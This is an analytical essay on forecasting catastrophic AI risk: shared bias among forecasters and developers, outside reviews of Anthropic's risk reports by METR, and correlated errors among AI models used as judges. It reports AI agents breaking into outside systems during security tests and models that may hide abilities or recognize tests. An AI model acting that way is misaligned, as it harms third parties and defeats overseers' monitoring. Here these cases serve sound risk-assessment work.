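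Forecasters' estimates suggest that they are also unsure how much AI capability adds to the danger. In the earlier biology study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the written test. AI did match them. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters in the wet-lab study later in 2025, their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

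The two panels had different members, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. The later panel may also have trusted safeguards to reduce the risk. In the earlier study, experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A more troubling possibility is that 0.3% has become the customary answer.

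After seeing the results, forecasters changed their opinions about risk much less than their opinions about capability. They learned that their forecasts for the trial had been too high by 1.9 in log-odds, but their median estimate of outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, or 0.4 in log-odds. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The forecasters had disagreed far more about the risk than about the trial. Before the results, the middle half of their risk estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If these estimates are roughly normal in log-odds, their standard deviation is about 3.9.

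Nobody can yet use forecasters' records on short-run questions to pick the right side on long-run ones. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-run risks. In the wet-lab study, the fifteen most accurate forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, not far from the overall median of 0.3%. These results don't prove that skill is irrelevant to judging catastrophes.

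Superforecasters and experts disagree widely about the danger from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports tournament estimates in which superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. In a smaller project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and had them look for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

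The two estimates are 5.3 apart in log-odds, so whatever the right answer is, at least one of the groups is wrong by 2.7 or more. People within each group broadly agree, so most of that error is shared within the group. At least one group therefore has a shared bias several times larger than most of those in the worked examples, though we can't tell from the gap which group it is.

### Do developers underrate the risk or overrate it?

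The heads of Anthropic and SpaceXAI put the probability of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, close to the worried camp's estimates. A developer who says 16% would overestimate the odds by a factor of about 160 if the true probability were 0.12%, and underestimate them by a factor of about 47 if it were 90%.

Some people do hold views that support a figure like 90%. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that very capable systems will pursue goals, and that with today's methods those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. They therefore expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. If they are right, every company trying to build it shares a very large positive B.

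The case that developers underrate the risk doesn't depend on such a high figure. The best argument for it is that the risk is hard to measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have just taught the models to do well on them. If such tests missed a danger, every developer would be too optimistic at once.

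Recent incidents seem to support this. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), a one-year follow-up to the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien say that OpenAI's summer incidents, in which its agents hacked other companies, also turned out much worse than the first announcements implied.

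These examples are weaker evidence of bias than they look. A first search for incidents can easily miss some but will rarely report one that didn't happen, so first counts would tend to be too low even at a company with no bias. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The incidents show that developers can be unaware of what their systems have done, but they are weaker evidence on whether developers underestimate the overall risk.

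The argument that the field shares the opposite error, overestimating AI's dangers, starts with the wet-lab trial, in which everyone overrated how much AI would help a would-be virus maker. People also tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and forecasts about AI may be especially prone to this. In a sample of 16 technology questions from before ChatGPT appeared, probabilities on the forecasting site Metaculus were 25 percentage points too high on average (Spiro 2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*). In the tournament, a rule that predicted no change did better than individual forecasters. People who believe that AI is immensely powerful are also more likely to found or join an AI company, and they could easily exaggerate its dangers as well as its benefits.

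If they exaggerate both the odds of catastrophe and the size of the gain, the effect on V is unclear. In the log-odds version of the model, doubling both leaves the estimated value of proceeding unchanged. A company could therefore greatly overrate the danger without becoming too cautious.

The success of the no-change rule isn't very reassuring either. It did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, and for a catastrophe it would look accurate until the year the catastrophe came. More generally, the evidence that people overrate AI's dangers comes from questions whose answers are now known, whereas the argument that developers underrate them is about what current tests can't detect. Better tests might refute that argument, but resolving more such questions won't.

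### An outside check on one developer

Independent reviewers can look for such blind spots. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of aims the developer did not intend, as low. It had rated this risk "very low" in February, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. The summary adds that Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after discovering a gap in its safety filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

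In October, METR published its assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

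Two assessors may both judge a model's risk to be low, one because its safeguards are good and the other because its abilities are limited. They may disagree about a more capable model with the same safeguards, because the first assessor's reason could still hold while the second's would be weaker. An observer who recorded only their verdicts on the first model would miss this difference.

The doubt about the methods matters more for shared bias. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. The verdict then reduces that chance only to 16%. Five such verdicts about the same risk would reduce it to 5% if they were independent. If the five developers used the same methods and the methods always failed together, it would stay at 16%.

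Anthropic lists several limitations that other developers could share. Its models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognize tests more often than it believes, and relevant abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about whether its alignment tests would catch a problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the corresponding risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

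These reviews are useful only to the extent that METR doesn't share Anthropic's blind spots. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could criticize its reasoning but not easily discover a danger that Anthropic's tests had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed only minor wording. METR had much more access to non-public data for the November review.

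Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's willingness to publish sharp criticism suggests that the ties haven't silenced it. But they could still make its errors resemble Anthropic's, since people who talk to one another every day tend to worry about the same things.

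### When the judges are AI models

Developers increasingly use AI for research and may also ask it to judge risk. Anthropic's August report already includes a review by Claude, its own model, of the company's misalignment assessment. Whether such judgments add anything to a group's view depends on how similar the models' errors are.

Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies. Spiro calculated each error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), then correlated the errors between models. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 between Gemini and each of the others, for an average of 0.77. The correlation barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the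 correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

The next table shows what this difference would mean for five estimates with a total standard deviation of 1, an average error of zero and a true value of −1. It uses 0.2 for people.

| | People (ρ = 0.2) | AI models (ρ = 0.77) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective number of estimates | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| At least one favors the harmful step | 51% | 32% |
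| All five favor it | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Their average favors it | 4.8% | 13% |

Five developers who each followed a different company's model would thus be less likely to include a lone enthusiast than five who relied on people, but over twenty times as likely to all be wrong. Adding more models would hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number is equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones.

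The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common, because an unlikely outcome raises every model's error, however well it reasoned. The Metaculus crowd had an average squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, and the three models averaged about 0.175. If the crowd's probabilities were perfect, luck would account for nearly half of the models' squared error, and the correlation between their avoidable errors would be about 0.5. The crowd isn't perfect, so the correct figure is between 0.5 and 0.77, which makes five such models equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.7 independent ones.

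The comparison with people is uncertain because Spiro took the human range from other research and did not measure it on these questions. The models are also old, and newer ones may resemble each other more or less than these do. Still, Kohli's nine AI judges also made correlated errors on a quite different task.

All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If this bias carried over to questions about AI risk, a model would overestimate the danger when asked whether a system will cause serious harm and underestimate it when asked whether the safeguards will hold. A developer can easily check for this by asking both questions and seeing whether the probabilities add up to 100%.

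The models' biases may have come from people. Across five subject areas, they had a correlation of 0.87 with the biases of the Metaculus crowd before ChatGPT's release. Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from their training data. But the correlation could be a coincidence, since it rests on only five areas, and it disappeared after ChatGPT's release. Spiro also found no sign that the models had influenced the crowd, though a study of that size would probably have missed a small effect.

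Whether AI advice helps a group of developers depends on where the errors come from. Suppose that each of five developers averages its own estimate with its model's, that people and models are equally accurate, and that errors have a correlation of 0.2 among people and 0.77 among models. If the models' errors are unrelated to the people's, the error variance of each developer's estimate falls from 1 to 0.5, and that of the five developers' average falls from 0.36 to 0.29. But if the correlation between people's and models' errors is above about 0.13, the average gets worse even though each developer's own estimate still improves. At a correlation of 0.2, each developer's variance falls to 0.6 while the variance of the average rises to 0.39. Developers wouldn't notice this loss if they saw only the accuracy of their own forecasts.
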